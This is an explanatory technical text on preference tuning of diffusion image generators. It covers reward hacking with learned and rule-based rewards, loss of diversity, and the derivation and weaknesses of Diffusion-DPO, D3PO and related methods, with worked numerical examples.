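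The run with HPSv3 produced images with too much saturation and contrast, and sometimes implausible shapes. The run with DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but produced muted colors, unrequested faces and, later in training, images that matched the prompt less well. Both reward models were trained on the same votes, so the votes alone probably did not determine the errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that starting from an image generator helps DiT-Reward judge structure, while starting from a vision-language model helps HPSv3 follow instructions. This is plausible but untested, since there was only one run for each reward model.

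DiT-Reward and the generator both started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so a mismatch between unrelated networks can't explain the reward hacking in that run. They still weren't trained together, because DiT-Reward stayed frozen throughout.

A rising score isn't a reliable warning sign in long runs either. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the trained score and the held-out PickScore rose together at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell while the trained score fluctuated strongly or leveled off. A developer who took a flat trained score to mean that training had safely converged could have kept a generator that was worse than an earlier checkpoint.

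### Hacking a reward that nobody learned from votes

In He and colleagues' OCR runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a fixed rule calculates the reward from the text that recognition software reads in an image:

r = max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0)

Here N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text, and N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to correct the text in the image. If the prompt is for a storefront with the word "GARDO" on it and one of the five letters is wrong, the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The software is a neural network, but it was trained to read text rather than predict which image people prefer.

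The runs below had no KL penalty. All measurements except the two task scores (GenEval and OCR accuracy) come from 200 prompts with four images each. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DINOv3, a network that represents images as vectors.

| Run | Steps | GenEval | OCR accuracy | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
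| Reference model | – | 0.63 | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| OCR reward, GRPO | 600 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 18.15 |
| GenEval reward, GRPO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| GenEval reward, DiffusionNFT | 400 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 28.8 | 11.78 |

Training on OCR accuracy greatly improved the text in the images but worsened every other measure in the table. GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.52, so the generator became less reliable at showing the right objects in the right number, color and position. He and colleagues describe noisy images with blurred backgrounds. *GDRO* reports that generators trained on text recognition made the letters so prominent that they crowded out the rest of the scene. Such images can earn the maximum reward of 1.0.

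The OCR rule is misspecified because it ignores backgrounds, anatomy and most of the prompt. It can't become outdated like a reward model fitted to votes, because it isn't based on votes. Optimizing for it also raises the reward while the images deteriorate, so reward hacking doesn't require a preference model.

Training on GenEval had more mixed effects. CLIPScore and OCR accuracy went up slightly, which suggests some of the improvement in prompt adherence was real. Aesthetic quality and ImageReward fell, and fell further with DiffusionNFT, even though that run took only a fifth as many steps.

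A broader rule may not be enough. In another Arena run, FLUX.2-dev's only reward was the fraction of checklist questions that its images passed. A vision-language model answered the questions, which covered objects, colors, relations, styles and text. The tuned generator won only about 37% of comparisons with the base model under each judge. Its images lost detail and sometimes omitted a requested style or setting, although the checklist was supposed to cover both.

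### Loss of variety

In He and colleagues' runs, diversity fell by 17% with the OCR reward and by 29% with the GenEval reward. With DiffusionNFT it fell by 46%. None of these rewards learned a preferred style from human votes, but preference rewards also reduce diversity. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports declining diversity in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards, and finds that a KL penalty only partly prevents it. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to reward models that score particular styles, compositions and colors higher, so outputs converge on them with repeated optimization. Their survey mentions DivGenBench, a benchmark designed to measure this loss of diversity.

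Images can lose variety even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose the reference model makes three kinds of castle equally often, and people's true liking for them is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Even if the reward model reproduces these values perfectly, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.1 gives the three kinds shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. With β = 0.02, the best-liked kind gets more than 99%. People vote on which of two images is better, not which set of images is better, so a reward model trained on more of these votes still wouldn't learn that someone wants several different castles.

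*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) explains why a common measure of randomness doesn't detect the collapse. In methods such as Flow-GRPO, the bell curve behind each sampling step has an entropy, for each value in the latent, of

½ · log(2πe · v)

where v is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds. The center, the only part of the curve that the network predicts, doesn't appear in the formula, and the noise schedule fixes v. Training can therefore move the centers of all the runs for a prompt toward the same picture without changing the entropy at all.

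In the paper's experiments, both the diversity of the images and the variance of their rewards declined during training. According to the paper, each update moves the generator toward a target distribution in which above-average images are more probable than before. The update reduces KL(generator ‖ target), which averages over the images that the generator makes, so leaving out other images increases it only a little. If the target contains two compositions in equal shares, a generator that makes only one of them has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Making both equally often would reduce the divergence to zero, so collapse is possible but not required under this formula. However, the target itself becomes narrower with each update.

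Metrics that score one image at a time can miss a loss of diversity. He et al. trained another generator on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, this time with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. After 400 steps, its score on HPSv3, a held-out quality metric, had risen from 9.70 to 11.51, while diversity had fallen from 21.84 to 13.87. Judged by HPSv3 alone, the run succeeded, but a user who asked for four images would have received four that looked more alike than before training.

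Some loss of variety is desirable. If a generator gets the number of objects wrong in a third of its images, some of its diversity comes from those mistakes, and correcting them would reduce it. The vector distances that He and colleagues use can't distinguish this reduction from a loss of variety among correct images. A fairer comparison would measure diversity only among images that satisfy the prompt, before and after tuning.

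## How direct preference methods remove the separate reward model

In two-stage tuning, the generator learns from people's votes through a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models, removes the separate reward model. It uses the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to rewrite the reward in terms of the generator, then fits the generator directly to the votes.

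### From the votes to the generator

The exact solution gives the best generator for a known reward:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

DPO asks the reverse question: for which reward would a given generator be the best one? Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, c) = β · log[p*(x | c)/p_ref(x | c)] + β · log Z(c)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for images that the generator makes more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less often. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two images for the same prompt, and DPO never has to compute Z(c). Putting the trained generator p_θ in place of p* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

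−log σ( β · log[p_θ(x_w | c)/p_ref(x_w | c)] − β · log[p_θ(x_l | c)/p_ref(x_l | c)] )

This is the stage-one loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The substitution therefore doesn't restrict which preferences the generator can learn.

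Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the generator equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that people prefer the winner is 50%. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 · log 4, or 0.14, and the prediction rises to 53%. For the prediction to reach 73%, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow 22,000-fold. A one-point difference in reward produces the same change in two-stage tuning with this β.

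Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is the implicit reward. As in stage one, the pairs ranked most wrongly therefore count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, training can cause a language model to degenerate.

### Why diffusion models need a different loss

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive words, which are easy to compute. A diffusion model can reach the same image by many paths through noisy intermediate images, so the image's probability is a total over all of them. Solving a differential equation also gives this probability, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation, and that gradients passed through the whole sampling process can vanish or explode.

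Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 to avoid this calculation. They derived its loss from the DPO loss in five steps, only some of which are exact.

1. **Reward whole paths.** The reward and the KL penalty now apply to the path x_T, …, x_0 instead of the finished image alone. The DPO algebra carries over, but the objective changes. The divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images, so the penalty also covers changes in the path that leave the image as it was.
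2. **Split the path into steps.** Both models start from the same kind of noise, so the log-ratio for a path is the sum of the log-ratios for its T steps. This is exact.
3. **Use one step at a time.** The path loss adds up all the steps, averages over possible paths, and only then applies −log σ. Diffusion-DPO applies −log σ to a single random step, after multiplying that step's contribution by T, and averages afterwards. Because −log σ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the result is never smaller than the path loss. Training therefore lowers an upper bound.
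4. **Add noise to the finished image.** A collection of votes contains finished images without the paths that produced them. Diffusion-DPO makes the noisy image x_t by adding noise to x_0, as in ordinary training. This is an approximation, because the generator's own paths to that image may look different.
5. **Replace probabilities with errors.** Each step draws from a bell curve, whose log-probability falls with the squared distance from its center. The log-ratio therefore becomes a difference in denoising error, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. According to *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), developers often treat this factor as a constant, which changes how much each step counts.

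The outcome is easiest to read with a symbol for the generator's improvement over the reference model on one noisy image:

g(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

When g is positive, the tuned generator predicts the noise better than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss, which Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write with all four errors, is the average over pairs, steps and noise of

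−log σ( β · T · ω · [g(x_w) − g(x_l)] )

where ω is the constant from the fifth step. For each pair, training picks a random noise level, adds noise to both images, and has both networks predict the noise in each. It then adjusts the generator to widen the gap between g(x_w) and g(x_l), which can happen even if the generator gets worse at both images. No update requires generating a new image.

Very small differences in error can strongly affect the prediction. If β · T · ω is 1,000 and the generator's error is 0.001 lower than the reference model's on the winner and 0.001 higher on the loser, the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 88%.

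The bound in the third step can be loose. Suppose that, after multiplication by βT, half the steps of a path favor the winner by 4 and half favor the loser by 2. The average is 1 in the winner's favor, so the path loss is 0.31, but the average of the single-step losses is 1.07. The two are equal only if every step favors the winner by the same amount. Training can therefore lower the bound just by making the steps more even. It also pushes the generator to favor the winner at every noise level, even if the two images differ only in fine texture that heavy noise hides.

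The error from adding noise to finished images is harder to estimate. A well-trained diffusion model approximately reverses the noising process, so adding noise to finished images should be a reasonable approximation for images the reference model could have made. The approximation is less certain for images from other generators, and it may get worse as tuning changes the generator's denoising paths.

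*The Principles of Diffusion Models* also drops the logistic function, leaving only the weighted difference in errors. That version no longer gives less weight to pairs the generator already ranks correctly. Removing that weighting could make language models degenerate, so the logistic function is probably worth keeping.

### Methods that keep the real path

Developers can avoid adding noise to finished images if they generate the images themselves and save the intermediate steps. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, do this in a method called D3PO. People compare images that the current generator has just made, and training uses the paths behind those images. Applying the DPO loss to a complete path would mean storing gradients for 20 to 50 steps, which they estimate would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory. D3PO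 therefore applies the loss to each step separately:

−log σ( β · log[p_θ(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t, c)/p_ref(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t, c)] − β · log[p_θ(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t, c)/p_ref(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t, c)] )

People see only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every denoising step toward the preferred image was better than the matching step toward the rejected one. Programs that learn to play games often make the same assumption when they treat every move in a won game as good.

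D3PO's derivation has a weakness that ordinary DPO's doesn't. For a single denoising step, the normalizing constant depends on the current noisy image as well as the prompt. D3PO starts both images from the same noise, so the constant cancels at the first step. After that, the two noisy images differ, so the constants may not cancel. The paper's formula for the best policy omits the constant.

In each of five rounds of one experiment, people marked the deformed images among 1,000 that the generator made from the prompt "1 hand". The tuned generator from each round became the reference model for the next. The share of normal hands rose markedly over the five rounds.

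In another experiment, on prompt adherence, 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Five other raters then judged which of four generators' images best matched each of 300 prompts.

| Generator | Share of raters' choices |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.7% |
| Trained further on the preferred images | 11% |
| Reward-weighted training | 18.7% |
| D3PO | 55.7% |

D3PO won more than 50% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Of the methods it was compared with, only reward-weighted training uses a reward model, multiplying the ordinary training loss on each image by that image's reward. The raters saw no images from generators trained by policy gradients or reward backpropagation, so this test doesn't show whether D3PO beats those methods. In separate tests with automatic objectives, such as the aesthetic score, D3PO was trained only on which image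 scored higher, but it raised the scores almost as much as methods that used the scores themselves.

D3PO gives all steps equal weight. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, argue that early steps should count for more because they set an image's outline and its main match with the prompt. They assume that each step earns a hidden reward of its own, and they multiply the reward at step t, counted from pure noise, by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. The loss becomes

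−log σ( C · E_t[ log-ratio of the winner's step t − log-ratio of the loser's step t ] )

Here each log-ratio compares the tuned generator with the reference model, C has the same role as β, and E_t is an average over steps with weights proportional to γ^t. With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the first ten steps receive 65% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. Reward backpropagation through only the last steps has the opposite emphasis.

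The normalizing constants don't cancel here either, but the paper proves that with a strong enough KL penalty, there is an equivalent reward for which the winner's constant is at least as large as the loser's. Leaving out both constants then underestimates the probability of the observed vote, so training raises a lower bound on that probability.

Yang, Chen and Zhou tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100,000 generated paths, collected in ten stages. They used HPSv2 to choose the winner in each pair.

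| Generator | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | How often people preferred the early-weighted generator to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 27.12 | 5.62 | 76.8% |
| Equal weight on all steps | 29.04 | 5.94 | 65.1% |
| More weight on early steps, γ = 0.9 | 30.09 | 6.31 | – |

HPSv2 supplied the training labels, so the human comparisons are the best evidence that the early steps matter. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the generator's predicted final image was recognizably a rabbit by the third to fifth of the 50 steps, when the other generators' predictions were still hard to identify.

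### What disappears and what remains

The three methods all omit the reward from the loss, but they differ in where their images and labels come from.

| | Diffusion-DPO | D3PO | Early-step weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Fixed collection | Current generator | Current generator, in stages |
| Choice of winner | People | People, or an automatic score in some tests | ImageReward or HPSv2 |
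| Noisy images | Noise added to finished images | Saved paths | Saved paths |

Diffusion-DPO departs furthest from two-stage training because it has no frozen reward model to score new images, so training can't search for images that such a model overrates. The version of the early-weighted method that Yang, Chen and Zhou tested still uses a frozen reward model to judge new images. That model returns a choice between images instead of a score, but its errors can still reach the generator.

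Lamba and colleagues count avoiding a misspecified reward model as an advantage of direct methods. These methods avoid the errors a separate reward model would introduce, but the votes themselves can also be flawed. If voters overlook a missing object, a direct method trains the generator on that same preference. The implicit reward can also be wrong about images that nobody voted on. Lamba and colleagues also note a drawback of direct methods, which is that they need preference pairs for training, while a separate reward model can score images for new prompts and be reused in several training runs.

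Diffusion-DPO fixes those pairs before training starts, so the votes become outdated as the generator changes, as they do for a frozen reward model. Many of the images may also have come from other generators. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends collecting pairs from models close to the intended one. When that isn't possible, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the winning outputs, which brings it closer to the source of the data.

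Every version keeps the reference model as an anchor, and the KL penalty is now part of the loss through the ratio p_θ/p_ref. The implicit reward contains a logarithm because the penalty is a KL divergence. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive the corresponding loss for other measures of distance between the two models. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, gave the best compromise between human preference, prompt adherence and variety.

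Direct methods also train on votes that mix looks with prompt adherence. Yang, Kim and colleagues used PickScore to measure the gap in quality between the two images in each pair of Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset often used for Diffusion-DPO. Most gaps were small, and pairs with small gaps usually differed only in style. They then selected 0.5% of the data, favoring pairs with large gaps and prompts that were clear, harmless and varied. When they trained SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, on this selection, people preferred its images 17% more than those of a model trained on the full dataset, and training took less than 1% of the GPU time.

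With this selection, a frozen reward model, PickScore, now influences which votes the generator learns from, but it doesn't change the votes themselves. The filter uses only the size of the score gap, so it can keep a pair even when PickScore gives a much higher score to the image that the voter rejected.

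## Whether direct preference methods avoid misaligned images

Diffusion-DPO tunes a generator without a frozen reward model, so the generator can't learn to over-saturate images by exploiting a separate network that scores saturation too highly. The generator can still produce misaligned images because the loss compares its denoising errors on two images, and this comparison can improve even when the error on the image people chose increases.

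### A wider margin with a worse winner

The Diffusion-DPO loss falls when the generator's error on the winner drops relative to its error on the loser. Suppose both errors start at 0.10, the same as the reference model's, and the factor β · T · ω is 50. The loss for this pair is log 2, or 0.693. Training then raises the winner's error to 0.12 and the loser's to 0.20. The winner's error has risen by 0.02 and the loser's by 0.10, so the margin is 0.08 and the loss is

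−log σ(50 · 0.08) = 0.018

The loss has fallen by 97%, even though the generator now predicts the noise in the preferred image less accurately. The loss would be just as low if the error on the preferred image had dropped to 0.02 while the error on the rejected image stayed at 0.10.

Raising the loser's error is often the easier way to widen the margin. The winner's error can't fall far, because a noisy image doesn't reveal exactly which noise it contains, while the loser's error can rise without limit. The gradient of a squared error also grows with the error, so the push away from the loser gets stronger as the loser's error rises. The logistic function eventually weakens the whole update, and in the example it reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.018. With a smaller β, the margin has to grow much larger before the update weakens.

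If both images become less likely, other images must become more likely. Suppose that for some prompt, the reference model makes images like the winner 30% of the time, images like the loser 30% of the time, and other images 40% of the time. If tuning changes these shares to 10%, 1% and 89%, the winner becomes ten times as likely as the loser, and the DPO loss falls. But 89% of the images are now of kinds that nobody compared, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on their quality.

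In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on votes from Pick-a-Pic and tracked the two errors for 2,000 steps. The margin widened as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers rose. In a longer run, the HPSv2 score and PickScore rose at first, then leveled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. Generators trained on frozen reward models show similar symptoms, but this training used no reward model.

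Their remedy limits the influence of the loser. Write ∇_w and ∇_l for the gradients of the two errors, η for the step size, and λ for the weight on the loser, which is 1 in ordinary training. To a first approximation, an update changes the winner's error by

−η · (‖∇_w‖² − λ · ∇_w · ∇_l)

The winner's error rises if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is large enough. For example, if ∇_w has length 1, ∇_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, their dot product is 1.6. An ordinary update then raises the winner's error by 0.6η. Any λ up to 1/1.6, or 0.625, prevents the increase.

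Computing this limit from the gradients for all the weights made training take 72% longer. Fu and colleagues therefore estimated it from the gradients with respect to the predicted noise, which added almost no training time, and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. For Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the factor was 0.1, so the losing image had at most a tenth of the influence that the estimate allowed.

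The table gives average scores on prompts from HPSv2's test set. All except ImageReward are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 20.88 | 26.97 | 34.80 | −0.047 |
| Trained on winners only | 21.68 | 28.38 | 35.91 | 0.662 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 35.52 | 0.171 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 21.74 | 28.27 | 36.00 | 0.621 |
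| SDXL, untuned | 22.90 | 29.00 | 38.47 | 0.905 |
| Trained on winners only | 22.28 | 28.83 | 38.06 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 29.27 | 38.40 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 23.08 | 29.38 | 38.79 | 1.033 |

The safeguard improved all four scores for both generators, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary training on the winners alone did about as well. Much of the benefit there seems to come from reducing the losers' influence, since a λ kept fixed during training achieved 63% of the safeguard's gain in PickScore and 71% in HPSv2. On SDXL, training on the winners alone lowered every score, so the comparison with losers was useful.

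Fu and colleagues evaluated published checkpoints of existing methods where they could, so the models with and without the safeguard may differ in other ways. The scores are all automatic, and PickScore's developers trained it on votes from the same website that supplied the training pairs. The safeguard barely improved prompt adherence. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded generator beat the Diffusion-DPO generator in 79% of comparisons when scored by HPSv2, but in only 52.5% when scored by CLIP. On a newer generator, Ovis-U1, the GenEval score was 0.89 before tuning, 0.88 after DPO and 0.89 after DPO with the safeguard.

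The safeguard guarantees only that a small step will not raise the error on the winner used to compute that step. An update can still raise the error on winners in other pairs, or on the same winner at a different noise level.

### Images that stop looking realistic

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, like a thin, curved sheet in a much larger space. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective only moves probability around within the sheet, because an image the reference model never makes keeps a probability of zero. In practice, training changes the network's weights, which can move the images off the sheet. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* calls this "manifold drift" and considers it a root cause of reward hacking.

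The paper's theorem considers the image that the reference model makes from one block of noise. An update of size α moves that image by a distance roughly proportional to α. If the image moves along a smooth sheet, it can depart from the plane touching the sheet at the image's starting point only by a distance proportional to α², which is far smaller for small steps. So if the update also pushes the image at right angles to the sheet, a small enough step must move the image off the sheet.

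This condition is sufficient for drift, but the theorem doesn't show that every DPO update meets it. The theorem applies to any loss, so training on a reward model can cause drift in the same way. It also assumes an idealized generator whose images lie exactly on a sheet with no thickness. A smooth flow can't map noise that fills the whole space onto such a sheet, because the flow can be run backward. A real generator's images lie near the sheet, and the theorem doesn't establish how far from it they end up.

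The paper therefore tests the idea on a curved surface in three dimensions. Points on two bumps are winners, and points in a dip between them are losers. The paper trains a small flow model on the surface, then tunes it with each method for 10,000 steps. A generated point counts as on the surface if its height is within 0.15 of the correct value. The combined score averages the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and on a bump. FlowDPO is the version of Diffusion-DPO for flow models.

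| Method | In the bumps' area, at any height | On the surface | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% | 0.033 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO with Diffusion-SDPO's safeguard, β = 1 | 66.1% | 21.6% | 0.215 |
| FlowDPO with Diffusion-SDPO's safeguard, β = 100 | 42.2% | 91.3% | 0.644 |
| Training on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.858 |
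| FlowDPO, β = 1, plus training on winners | 91.7% | 88.5% | 0.857 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.899 |

FlowDPO either learned the preference or stayed on the surface, but never both. The bumps take up 40% of the surface's length, so a model with 43.4% of its points there has probably learned very little. At β = 1, nearly all the points were in the right area, but none was on the surface. The margin example suggests this is because training can keep making the loser worse for much longer at β = 1. A pair's weight falls to 0.018 at a margin of 0.04 when β = 100, but when β = 1 it doesn't fall that far until the margin reaches 4.

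ThermoDPO, the paper's own method, adds the winner's error to the loss. Write Δ_w and Δ_l for the changes in the two errors relative to the reference model, ℓ_w for the winner's full error, and s for the position on the path from noise (0) to image (1). The version in the experiments minimizes the average of

τ · log[1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp(s² · ℓ_w/τ)]

where τ is a temperature that gets smaller toward the image end of the path. Without the last term, this is the FlowDPO loss on a different scale. With it, the loss can never be lower than s² · ℓ_w, so training can't bring it close to zero by making the loser worse while the winner's error stays high.

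The toy results favor ThermoDPO, but the simplest method, training on winners alone, also did well. It scored 0.858, and adding FlowDPO to it brought no improvement. After 100,000 steps, winner-only training reached 0.954, higher than ThermoDPO after 10,000. The toy task suits this method unusually well because every winner is a flawless point on the surface.

Another experiment in the same paper tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. The untuned generator made 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts, and a scorer based on text recognition picked one winner and one loser per prompt. The results below use a guidance scale of 4.5.

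| Generator | OCR accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Trained on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a penalty on distance from the reference model | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO improved the text in the images but made the generator much worse at showing the requested objects. The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained this generator directly on OCR accuracy, scoring new images throughout training. FlowDPO had this effect using only a fixed set of pairs, without scoring new images.

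The narrow OCR labels can't fully explain the damage, because training on the winning images chosen by the same scorer raised GenEval to 0.70. A mismatch with another generator can't explain it either, because all the images came from the untuned generator. The most likely cause is how FlowDPO uses the losing images.

The effect of FlowDPO also depends on the guidance scale. At a scale of 2, it lowered GenEval only from 0.53 to 0.49 and raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18. Some of the damage at a scale of 4.5 may therefore come from combining the tuned weights with strong guidance, although tuning lowered GenEval at both scales.

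A second experiment, on a FLUX.2 model with 4 billion parameters, gave similar results. FlowDPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.66, while ThermoDPO raised it to 0.78. The evidence from human judgment is much weaker, since a single author compared the images for 30 prompts.

### Where the pairs come from

The Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two images for the same prompt, whichever generator made them. In theory, Diffusion-DPO would therefore reach the same result wherever its preference pairs came from, as long as it had unlimited votes covering every kind of image and the generator being trained was flexible enough to fit them.

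When votes are limited, the source of the images being voted on determines what the generator can learn. Suppose all the images in a collection came from an older generator that often drew six fingers, while the generator being tuned draws hands well but repeats objects in the background. The new generator will learn a lot about hands from those votes and almost nothing about repeated objects.

A mismatch would explain why training on winners alone helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harmed SDXL. Such training makes the generator imitate the winners, which were probably better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's usual images but worse than SDXL's. Comparing each winner with a loser can reduce the problem. If both images have the dull textures of an older generator, those textures largely cancel, and the generator being trained learns mainly from how the two images differ.

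Developers can also avoid the mismatch by making new preference pairs with the current generator. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. For each prompt, the generator made eight images in only ten denoising steps. Five automatic scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic score and ImageReward) ranked them. The image with the best average rank became the winner and the one with the worst the loser.

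Comparing winners with losers clearly helped with these quickly made images. On three sets of test prompts, averaged over the five scorers, SDXL trained only on its own winners beat the untuned model in 38–43% of comparisons, while SDXL trained with online DPO beat it in 72–75%. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result of winner-only training to the low quality of images made in ten steps.

They didn't compare online DPO with DPO on a fixed collection. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the same base model, also with prompts from HPSv2, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often each tuned generator beat untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

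| Judged by | DPO on fixed human votes (Fu and colleagues) | Online DPO with automatic labels (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| HPSv2 | 69.5% | 85.1% |
| Aesthetic score | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| CLIP | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| ImageReward | 63.5% | 80.4% |

Online DPO did better on every measure, but the comparison isn't fair because the five scorers that chose its training pairs also evaluated the results, and the two projects used different training settings. The difference was smallest on CLIP, the only one of the five scorers not trained on people's votes or ratings of images.

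Like the early-weighted method, this online procedure brings back separate, frozen scorers whose errors can reach the generator. Averaging the ranks stops one extreme score from dominating, but it preserves any bias that most scorers share, such as higher scores for attractive faces.

SDXL shows the same imbalance between looks and content on PartiPrompts, another set of test prompts. Online DPO beat the untuned generator in 80% of comparisons by ImageReward and 77% by the aesthetic score, but only 47% by CLIP, even though CLIP scores were also used to choose the pairs. Online training can avoid automatic scorers if people judge the new images, as in D3PO, but this requires new votes in every round.

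Hu and colleagues also criticize direct methods for relying, as reward models do, on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a single level of quality and so can't represent circular preferences. A group of people might prefer image A to B for its colors, B to C for its composition, and C to A for its detail. Their method treats tuning as a game in which the generator is trained to make images that people would prefer to those of its previous version. It anchors the new generator partly to the reference model and partly to that previous version.

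On average, this method beat online DPO on every set of test prompts. The experiments can't show whether circular preferences contributed to the improvement, because average ranks always put the eight images in a consistent order. The improvement may come from the changed anchor alone. Weakening that anchor by reducing the reference model's share from one-half to one-ninth raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic score slightly but lowered its CLIPScore from 34.6 to 34.1.

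### When DPO matches two-stage training

The main theoretical argument for DPO is that it leads to the same generator as two-stage training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition on the reference model. For two images, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

log[p*(x_w)/p*(x_l)] = log[p_ref(x_w)/p_ref(x_l)] + (r_w − r_l)/β

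The right-hand side must be positive for every pair, so that the best generator produces the winner more often than the loser. This condition fails if the reference model is much more likely to generate the loser than the winner.

Suppose the reference model makes the loser 100 times as often as the winner, and the winner's reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 0.2, tuning multiplies the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by 12, so the loser is still about 8 times as likely. The DPO loss nevertheless falls from 0.69 to 0.47, because it measures only the change from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the condition holds, and the winner ends up 1.5 times as likely as the loser. The condition is therefore most likely to fail when the reference model is bad at making what people want, which is when tuning is most needed.

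Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives when the condition fails, but this seems too strong. They acknowledge that the best generator under two-stage training also favors the loser then. DPO's derivation depends only on how the generator changes relative to the reference model, and does not require the generator to favor the winner. In the example, a reward difference of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer the winner. If the votes accurately reflect this percentage, the DPO loss is lowest at the same point that two-stage training would reach, whether or not the condition holds. The condition is better understood as a test of whether this shared solution favors the winners.

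Their remedy changes the DPO loss so that the winner's probability has to rise further relative to the loser's before the loss becomes small. With this change, a Llama 3 language model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability, rose from 28.9% to 32.6%. They report no image experiments, and the requirement may suit images less well, because a generator can reasonably give a particular view of a crowded street a lower probability than a picture of a blank wall, even if people prefer the street.

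The two approaches differ more clearly when each pair has few votes. If only one person judges a pair, the observed preference for the winner is 100%, even if only 62% of people would choose it. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the generator makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and it never reaches a minimum. A reward model can overfit a single vote in the same way. But once it is frozen, the difference between its two scores is finite, and the KL penalty limits how far that difference can move the generator. In DPO, β provides no such limit for a pair with a single vote.

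Yang and colleagues cite a study in which DPO's implicit rewards tended toward infinity and the model often gave even the preferred answers a probability near zero. In another study they cite, the implicit reward was much less accurate than a separate reward model on data unlike the training data. Removing the reward model can therefore make the learned preferences less reliable on new kinds of output.

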